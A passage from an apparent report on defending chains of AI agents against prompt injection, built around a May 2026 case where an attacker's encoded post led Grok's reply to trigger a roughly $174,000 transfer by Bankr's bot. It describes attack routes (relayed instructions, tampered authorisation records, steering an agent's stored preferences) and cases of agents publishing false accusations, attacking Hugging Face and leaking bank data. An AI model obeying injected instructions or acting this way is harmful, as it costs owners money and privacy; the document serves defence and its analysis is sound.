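Several systems pass labels from agent to agent. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies them along with messages inside a multi-agent system, and a model's explanation cannot remove one. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) addresses instructions that a tool has to decode, similar to those Grok apparently decoded in May. A software layer between the agents and their tools attaches an "untrusted" label as soon as a tool decodes something. The layer signs the label so that no agent can alter it, and keeps its own record of what each agent has been exposed to.

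In a test with 24 attack messages, every attack succeeded without a defence and 62.5% got past a keyword filter, but none got past signed labels. Unsigned labels worked equally well within one trusted system but failed when a compromised agent relayed them. The design only works if every tool call goes through the same layer, and xAI and Bankr share no such layer.

Separate organisations can exchange signed records instead. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a chain of four agents that handles a simulated medical expenses claim. The agents communicate through A2A, a common protocol for agent messages. Each agent signs its own requests, and a separate record shows what the patient's agent authorised. The checks rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. They missed the addition of a permission partway along the chain because the software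 verified which agents had handled the claim but not whether their permissions had grown.

In a further experiment, the hospital's agent was malicious. It legitimately held the secret key that protected the authorisation record, because every agent that checked or extended the record used the same key. The agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and resealed the record, which then passed all the insurer's checks. A digital signature would avoid this fault if the patient's side alone held the signing key, since the other agents could then verify the record but not rewrite it.

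*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the signing keys to a separate service instead of the agents. The service records what each agent does in a log the agent can't edit, and messages carry proof from that log. Permission to act starts with a named person's approval, and each handover can only narrow it. In a test with 712 false claims, this protocol accepted 10, all about events that had happened but had since been undone, while plain A2A accepted all 712. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test. The receiver still has to decide whose signing service to trust.

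Few operators are ready to carry an instruction's origin along a chain of agents. According to the 2025 AI Agent Index, cited in *HDP* (2026), only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that every agent in a signed chain must add its part, which nobody can always enforce when the agents run on different systems.

Tracking where an instruction came from is even harder on a social platform. X doesn't tell a bot what another account's operator or agent had read before posting. For Grok's replies, only xAI has that information. Even if xAI attached a label to each reply, a user could remove it by copying the words into a new post or publishing a screenshot. Content credentials, which attach a signed record of origin to a piece of media, don't solve this problem. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that they can connect an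 agent to its output but can't prove why the agent acted as it did. Nobody disputed that Grok wrote the 4 May reply, and that is what the credentials would have confirmed.

Losing a label doesn't endanger the owner's money if the executing agent treats every unlabelled post as public. But almost no posts have labels, so the bot would refuse nearly everyone, including customers who typed their own orders. Bankr could use a cruder system with one label for each account. All of Grok's replies would then be labelled "public", with no need to track them one by one. A customer's account could keep the "owner" label as long as the customer personally wrote every post.

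### Signing the action itself

With a signed order, the executing agent doesn't need to know who influenced the posts that carried it. The owner's device uses a private key to sign the exact terms, for instance a single payment of 20 dollars to a particular address before Friday. Anyone can check the signature, and changing one digit of the terms makes the signature invalid. An assistant could pass the order on without being trusted, because an order that a stranger got it to write would have no valid signature. The terms need a serial number and an expiry date, because otherwise somebody could copy the order from a public post and use it again.

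Owners of ordinary cryptocurrency wallets already sign each transaction, a step that Bankr's service removed for convenience.

Payment companies are developing signed orders for shopping agents. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a mandate is a signed record of who authorised a purchase, within what limits and until when. A mandate becomes "closed" once the checkout is final, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. It then authorises one specific amount for that checkout.

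Before that point, an open mandate gives the agent some room to choose. In Google's example, an agent buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, under instructions the user approved in advance. Here too, strangers' text could influence which seller the agent picks. The signature keeps the agent within the user's limits but doesn't ensure a good choice within them.

AP2 is still at an early stage. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 and released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group developing it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Mastercard contributed a related design, Verifiable Intent, which The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes as a tamper-resistant log of the user's identity,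 the instruction and the resulting action. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, a card-payment standards body, was working on a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the consumer had authorised.

There is little sign of everyday use of AP2 yet. Lumar (2026), a website analysis company, listed no verified production deployment by a third party as of 28 July, though a vendor's tracker could easily miss one. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction. AP2's mandates refer to a checkout, so Bankr would probably have to adapt them for a transfer like Grok's.

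### Tracing an agent to its owner

After a chain has done harm, investigators may need to find out who runs one of the agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for agents whose language model runs on a vendor's servers. An investigator, such as a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, for instance an unusual reference code in a support message. The vendor then searches a short period of its logs for the phrase. A match identifies the customer account behind the agent.

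An operator who expects this could rewrite incoming text to remove odd codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals that the agent needs for its work, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing those signals makes the agent worse at its task. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with simple codes when the operator isn't trying to hide. The method depends on the vendor's cooperation, and it doesn't cover agents that run entirely on their operator's own machines.

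The motivating example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Hugging Face contained the attack, but learned that an OpenAI agent was responsible only when the two companies connected their separate investigations.

The method would have added little in the Grok transfers, where the operators of both agents were known but the person who prompted Grok was not. It would have helped more if the attacker had used an agent to write the prompts. Even then, that agent would have had to keep reading long enough for an investigator to reach it, and the May attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

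### Who may raise a label

The main objection to the low-water-mark rule is that it stops useful chains as well as thefts. In the choir example, Wren's request to Namedesk began with a stranger's post, so it counts as public. If registering an address requires "owner", Namedesk refuses the request.

One problem is that two levels are too coarse. The choir's founder is a stranger to both companies, but she is entitled to spend her own money. In *Proof-of-Continuity*, the test is whether the requester is entitled to cause an action, even if only someone else can perform it. For example, a shopper with no banking powers can cause a payment company to move money.

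Costa and colleagues describe a finer label that could support such a test, the set of people who could have written a text. When an agent combines two texts, it also combines their sets. This is the effective-writers calculation applied to a single message. Namedesk could refuse to bill a customer unless everyone in the set is entitled to spend that customer's money. If Wren worked only from the founder's post, the set contains only the founder, leaving aside Wren's operator, and Namedesk can bill her. If Wren also searched the web for ideas, the set includes whoever wrote the results, so Namedesk can't bill her.

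Assistants search all the time, so in practice somebody has to be able to raise a label. There are several candidates, and an attacker could exploit each of them:

| Who raises the label | How | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Reads a text and endorses it | Hides an extra instruction in a long text |
| A quarantined model | Reduces the text to a yes or no | Influences the answer |
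| Several trusted sources | Confirm the same claim independently | Gets trusted tools to repeat the claim |
| A known author | Signs the text | Gets a bad passage into the text before the author signs it |

An owner can save work by endorsing a whole message instead of approving each task in it. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with ten tasks that would each normally need approval. One endorsement lets the agent do all ten, but it would also cover an eleventh task that the owner overlooked. Yocam and colleagues tested a procedure for raising labels that leaves an audit trail. It increased the share of legitimate tasks completed from 67% to 100% and let no attacks through, though only in their own test system.

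Costa and colleagues would let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because one bit of information can't contain an instruction. This is reasonable for an agent that manages a calendar, but if an agent controls a wallet and the question is whether to send money, a thief needs only to control that one answer. Ten such answers together can also select one of 1,024 options. The owner would have to fix the amount and recipient beforehand, so that strangers could influence only whether a payment takes place.

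Agreement between sources is easy to fake on a platform where one person can run many accounts. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore requires either agreement between at least two trusted, independent sources or fresh approval from the user for one specific action. The paper also guards against an agent summarising a stranger's text in its own words and against a trusted tool repeating that text. Grok's decoded reply would be an example of the latter.

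*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a signature from a known author, such as a software maintainer, might justify looser restrictions on that author's documents. This approach suits technical documentation better than social posts, whose authors are mostly strangers to the wallet's owner.

The posting agent should never be able to raise the label on its own posts, because a stranger could prompt it to do so.

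## Limits that hold whoever gave the instruction

A spending limit works even when a post's label is missing or wrong, which matters because few posts on X have labels. If Bankr's bot can send at most $500 a day from a wallet, an attacker who fools both Grok and the bot gets at most $500 from it that day. Ordinary code checks the amount after the language model has interpreted the order, so a cleverly worded post can't get around the limit.

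### Bankr's settings

Bankr has two layers of controls, and a transaction must satisfy both. One layer covers a whole wallet, however the order arrives. The other covers a single API key, which a developer's program uses to reach the wallet. In August 2026, Bankr's support page listed these controls for the whole wallet:

| Control | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | $500 | Refuses a transaction that would take spending over the past 24 hours above the limit |
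| Limit per transaction | $500 | Refuses any larger transaction |
| Permitted recipients | Off | Allows transfers only to listed addresses, with a waiting period for new ones |
| Block on arbitrary contract calls | Off | Refuses custom instructions to programs on the blockchain, but still allows standard operations such as swaps |
| Pause | Off | Stops all outgoing transactions |

According to Bankr's developer documentation, the owner has to log in to the website to change these settings, and a program with an API key can't do it. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, has a similar rule for its agent wallet. Customers can ask the agent what their daily limit is, but they have to open the Binance app to change it. Without such a rule, an attacker could get the agent to raise the limit and then order the transfer.

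Bankr also refuses a transaction if a limit is on and it can't find a dollar price for the tokens. Otherwise a thief could avoid the limit by taking obscure tokens. A wrong price would still be a problem, since a thief could take $1,000 worth of DRB a day if Bankr valued it at half its real price.

### When the limits appeared

The limits can't have been in force on Grok's wallet on 4 May 2026, because a single transaction took tokens worth about $174,000. In April, Bankr's developer guide, *Safety & Access Control*, did not mention spending limits. After the transfer, Bankr's founder pointed owners to several controls, but CryptoSlate's account of them includes no spending limit. Nor does the summary of Bankr's safety advice in an automated audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) on 11 May.

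Bankr's documentation listed both $500 defaults by 23 May and still listed them on 24 September, when Gen Agent Trust Hub published another audit. Judging from the documents, which can lag behind the software, Bankr probably introduced the limits between 11 and 23 May. The compromise of 14 wallets on 19 May falls in the same period, so it isn't clear which incident prompted the change.

Bankr tightened another default at about the same time. In the April guide, read-only mode was off by default, so an API key could move money once the developer had given it access to the agent. In the late May documentation, new keys are read-only unless the developer chooses otherwise.

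### What a daily limit does to a theft

At $500 a day, taking $174,000 from Grok's wallet would have required 348 daily payments, if DRB's price had stayed the same. Let B be the wallet's balance, D the daily limit and t the number of days until somebody pauses the wallet. A thief who takes the full allowance at once, and again every 24 hours, gets at most

min(B, D × (⌊t⌋ + 1)),

where ⌊t⌋ is t rounded down to a whole number.

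| Time until somebody pauses the wallet | Largest possible loss at $500 a day |
|---|---|
| Two hours | $500 |
| Six and a half days | $3,500 |
| Twenty-nine and a half days | $15,000 |

This formula assumes that every attempt to fool the agents works. Repeated attempts therefore can't push the loss above the limit, even if the assistant stops no malicious requests.

A thief can't take more in a day by splitting the theft into small transfers, because 500 payments of $1 use up as much of the daily limit as one payment of $500. The daily limit also makes Bankr's default per-transaction limit redundant, unless the owner raises the daily limit.

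Thieves who spread their withdrawals over many days are a bigger problem. Circle, which offers wallets for agents, lets owners set weekly and monthly caps as well as daily ones. If Grok's wallet had a monthly cap of $2,000, stealing $174,000 from it would take more than seven years.

Bankr's limit applies to each wallet, so someone with a method that worked on 1,000 wallets could take $500,000 a day without exceeding any limit. An operator could also cap the total its wallets send to any one new address, but a thief could respond by using many addresses. Bitcoinist reported that Bankr's remedy in May was to suspend everyone's transactions. This works against any number of addresses but stops all customers from using the service.

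The limit also inconveniences the owner. To make a $2,000 payment, the owner has to log in, raise the limit and remember to lower it afterwards. A stranger who can steer the account's posts could also use up the allowance and block the owner's payments for a day.

The limit can stop owners from withdrawing everything their wallets earn. HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a copy of the company's developer documentation from June 2026, puts the fee on trades of a new token at 1.2%, of which the creator gets 57%. If people trade more than about $73,000 of the token a day, the creator's wallet gains over $500 a day. A thief limited to $500 a day could not empty the wallet while trading stayed at that level, but the creator would have to raise the limit to withdraw all the income.

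### Approved recipients and small balances

A recipient allowlist would have stopped the May transfer, provided the attacker's address wasn't on it. The allowlist also applies to transfers below the spending limit. Bankr's default waiting period for a new address is 24 hours, so if an attacker gets into the settings and adds one, the owner can still remove it if they notice within a day.

The list doesn't stop an attacker from ordering payments to people already on it, who might include a former supplier. The larger drawback is inconvenience, because people use Bankr's bot to pay someone they have just met in a thread. Making them wait a day for each new recipient would remove much of the appeal, which may be why the list is off by default. For a wallet that only collects fees, a list with one address would barely inconvenience the owner.

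Owners can also limit how much money an agent can reach. An article in Fortune (2026), published three days after the May transfer, argued that people shouldn't pay from the place where they store their money. Its model is Apple Wallet, which can charge a bank account but doesn't hold the savings. Bankr similarly advises developers to open a separate account for an agent, fund it with limited amounts and top it up when necessary.

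A thief can steal at most $200 at a time from a wallet that holds $200, even with the private key, which might let them bypass Bankr's checks. Automatic top-ups weaken this protection. A wallet that refills to $200 every hour could lose $4,800 in a day unless the owner also limits the refills.

Trading fees built up in Grok's wallet while nobody managed the balance. The same could happen to other agents, because Bankr encourages developers to launch a token for an agent and use the trading fees to pay for its computing. Bankr could automatically move any funds above a set balance into a second wallet, where posts can't trigger spending.

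### Read-only access and actions that aren't payments

A read-only API key removes an agent's tools for transfers, swaps and token launches, but still lets it check balances and prices. This suits an agent that only monitors a portfolio. Such a key wouldn't have protected Grok's wallet, because the order reached Bankr's bot through a post, not an API key.

An agent with read-only access to a bank account can't move money, but it can still expose private information. In September 2026, xAI let customers connect their bank accounts to Grok Bot, a separate product whose agents do office work on a cloud computer. The connections are read-only, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that Grok Bot had exposed an executive's balances and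 spending to colleagues after agents shared one cloud computer.

Some risky actions don't have an obvious dollar value. Bankr's wallets can sign messages as well as transactions, and some signed messages let another party take tokens later. The documentation describes the dollar limits as rules for transactions, so a developer would need to check whether they also cover signed messages.

A limit on the number of actions is sometimes more useful. Bankr allows ordinary users one token launch a day and Club members ten, which would also restrain a loop like the one between Aether and Clanker. A wallet can also lose money by trading at a very bad price. For trades, Gen Agent Trust Hub's September audit lists a 15% limit on price impact, which is how far a trade moves the market price.

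Limiting the number of actions an agent can take doesn't help much when a single action can do the harm. Ash sent a false accusation to its whole mailing list in one email, so a limit of one email a day would not have prevented it. A limit on the number of recipients might have reduced the harm.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The controls so far limit the damage after an attacker has misled an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule about which abilities an agent should have together in the first place. It states that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

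- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must not operate on its own. It requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming email (A), has access to a private inbox (B) and sends replies (C). A developer could remove A by accepting email only from trusted senders, or B by running the assistant in a test environment without private data. To restrict C, the developer could let the assistant send new emails only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft.

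Bankr's bot had all three properties when it acted on Grok's reply. A stranger had influenced the text (A), and the bot could reach a wallet (B) and send money from it (C). But a developer who looked at each agent separately might have missed this. Grok had only A and C, because it processed strangers' posts and published replies but didn't control the wallet. If Bankr's developers assumed that the account holder's posts were trustworthy, their bot would have appeared to have only B and C.

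In a relay chain, developers should therefore count A as present if any earlier agent reads untrustworthy text. This extends Meta's rule, whose examples all concern single agents, and makes it quite strict, since nearly every useful agent that posts also reads text from strangers.

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. The Grokking campaign used only untrusted input and an assistant's ability to publish. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation, or other problems, such as spam and agents' own mistakes.

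### Asking a person

Human approval is useful only if the request reaches a person. If Bankr's bot had replied to Grok on X and asked it to confirm the transfer, Grok might have answered yes, and the attacker could have prompted that answer too. The request has to go somewhere the assistant can't post, such as an app on the owner's phone. CryptoSlate likewise recommends that an assistant prepare a transaction and the owner approve it in a separate wallet interface.

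xAI does this for its own shopping agent. Grok Bot asks the customer to approve every purchase, according to techAU's *Grok Bot can now go shopping with your money*. The payment company Stripe then issues a card that works for that payment only. A customer who approves the wrong purchase loses the price of that purchase, but the agent can't reuse the card.

Bankr's confirmation policy varies with the type of action. According to HivemindOS's copy of the documentation, the agent asks for explicit confirmation before making a purchase in its web browser. Transactions that a developer submits directly through the API go ahead immediately, without a prompt. Customers can also tell the agent not to ask for confirmation on trades under $50. Bankr saves this preference in the agent's memory and applies it everywhere the customer uses the agent, including on X.

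Setting a preference in conversation is convenient, but less secure than requiring a login. A stranger who can steer an account's posts might also be able to change the preference. No published report describes such an attack on Bankr.

A confirmation threshold also leaves small payments unprotected. If Bankr applied the same $50 threshold to transfers, ten payments of $49 would move $490 without confirmation. The owner would need a separate daily limit on unconfirmed payments, well below the overall limit.

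People may also approve a request without reading it. Meta lists "a user blindly confirming a warning interstitial" (a warning screen) among the ways a system that follows its rule can still fail, but doesn't say how often this happens. As an illustration, if an owner reads one request in five and approves the rest unread, four out of five fraudulent payments would go through.

People would probably give each request more attention if they received fewer of them. An agent could ask only about new recipients and unusually large amounts, and show the recipient and the dollar value in its own interface. The explanation of the request shouldn't come from the posting agent, because an attacker may have influenced that agent.

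### Who can install each control

| Who | What they can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's developer | Screen replies, require approval for the assistant's own purchases, and log in to manage any wallet linked to its account | It may not know that a wallet exists |
| The platform | Set conditions for approving bots, and suspend bots that break them | It doesn't control the wallet |
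| The executing agent's operator | Set default limits, require confirmation, and refuse to sign a transaction | Each restriction makes the service less convenient |
| The account holder | List recipients, lower the limits, move money elsewhere, and turn off orders from replies | They have to know about the wallet and its settings |

The account holder can't be the only safeguard, because some wallets, like Grok's, have nobody looking after them. Even an attentive owner could miss some settings. In May, Bankr's founder mentioned a switch that stops the Bankr bot from acting on an account's replies, but the August support page doesn't list it among the wallet controls.

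X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, make users "ultimately responsible" for actions taken with their account or by applications associated with it. By that standard, xAI is responsible for what Grok posts, but it is less clear whether xAI is also responsible for a transfer made by a service it never signed up for.

Once X approves an AI reply bot, the same rules allow the bot one automated reply per interaction and require that users can easily stop the replies. X's developer guidelines also require each bot to link to an account that a person manages, which at least gives people someone to contact.

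X's rules also require express consent before an app takes automated actions through someone else's account. The examples include posting, sending messages and following people, but not creating a wallet for an account or spending from it because of a post. A general rule requires developers to avoid surprising users and to ask permission if unsure, and X could reasonably apply that to automatic wallets. But X's recent changes were aimed at automated spam. PiunikaWeb reported that X's head of product called the February restrictions the first step in an anti-spam campaign, "Operation Kill the bots".

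X could require spending protections before approving a bot that moves money, such as a low starting limit on every new wallet. X can't see how the operator's software decides what to sign, so it would have to test the bot or rely on the operator's word.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recognises that responsibility is divided. It warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. This is harder when the agent belongs to another company.

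Reid and colleagues describe federated governance, a middle level between a single organisation's agents and the open internet. Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, but none can control the whole system. A platform could provide such rules for payment bots. Reid and colleagues find that, in general, as agents cross more boundaries, the deploying organisation has less power over the controls, which depend more on shared frameworks and public infrastructure.

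Spending limits are an exception because the executing agent's operator can impose them alone. Bankr didn't need xAI's permission, a change to Grok or a new rule from X to set them, and it didn't need to know who had written the May message.

The default setting matters most for wallets nobody has claimed. Bankr's published settings don't make clear whether the new limits automatically cover wallets created before May 2026, such as Grok's. Even if they do, a thief could still take $500 a day, and no owner could pause the wallet. A limit of zero until somebody logs in would be safer and wouldn't inconvenience users who had already logged in.
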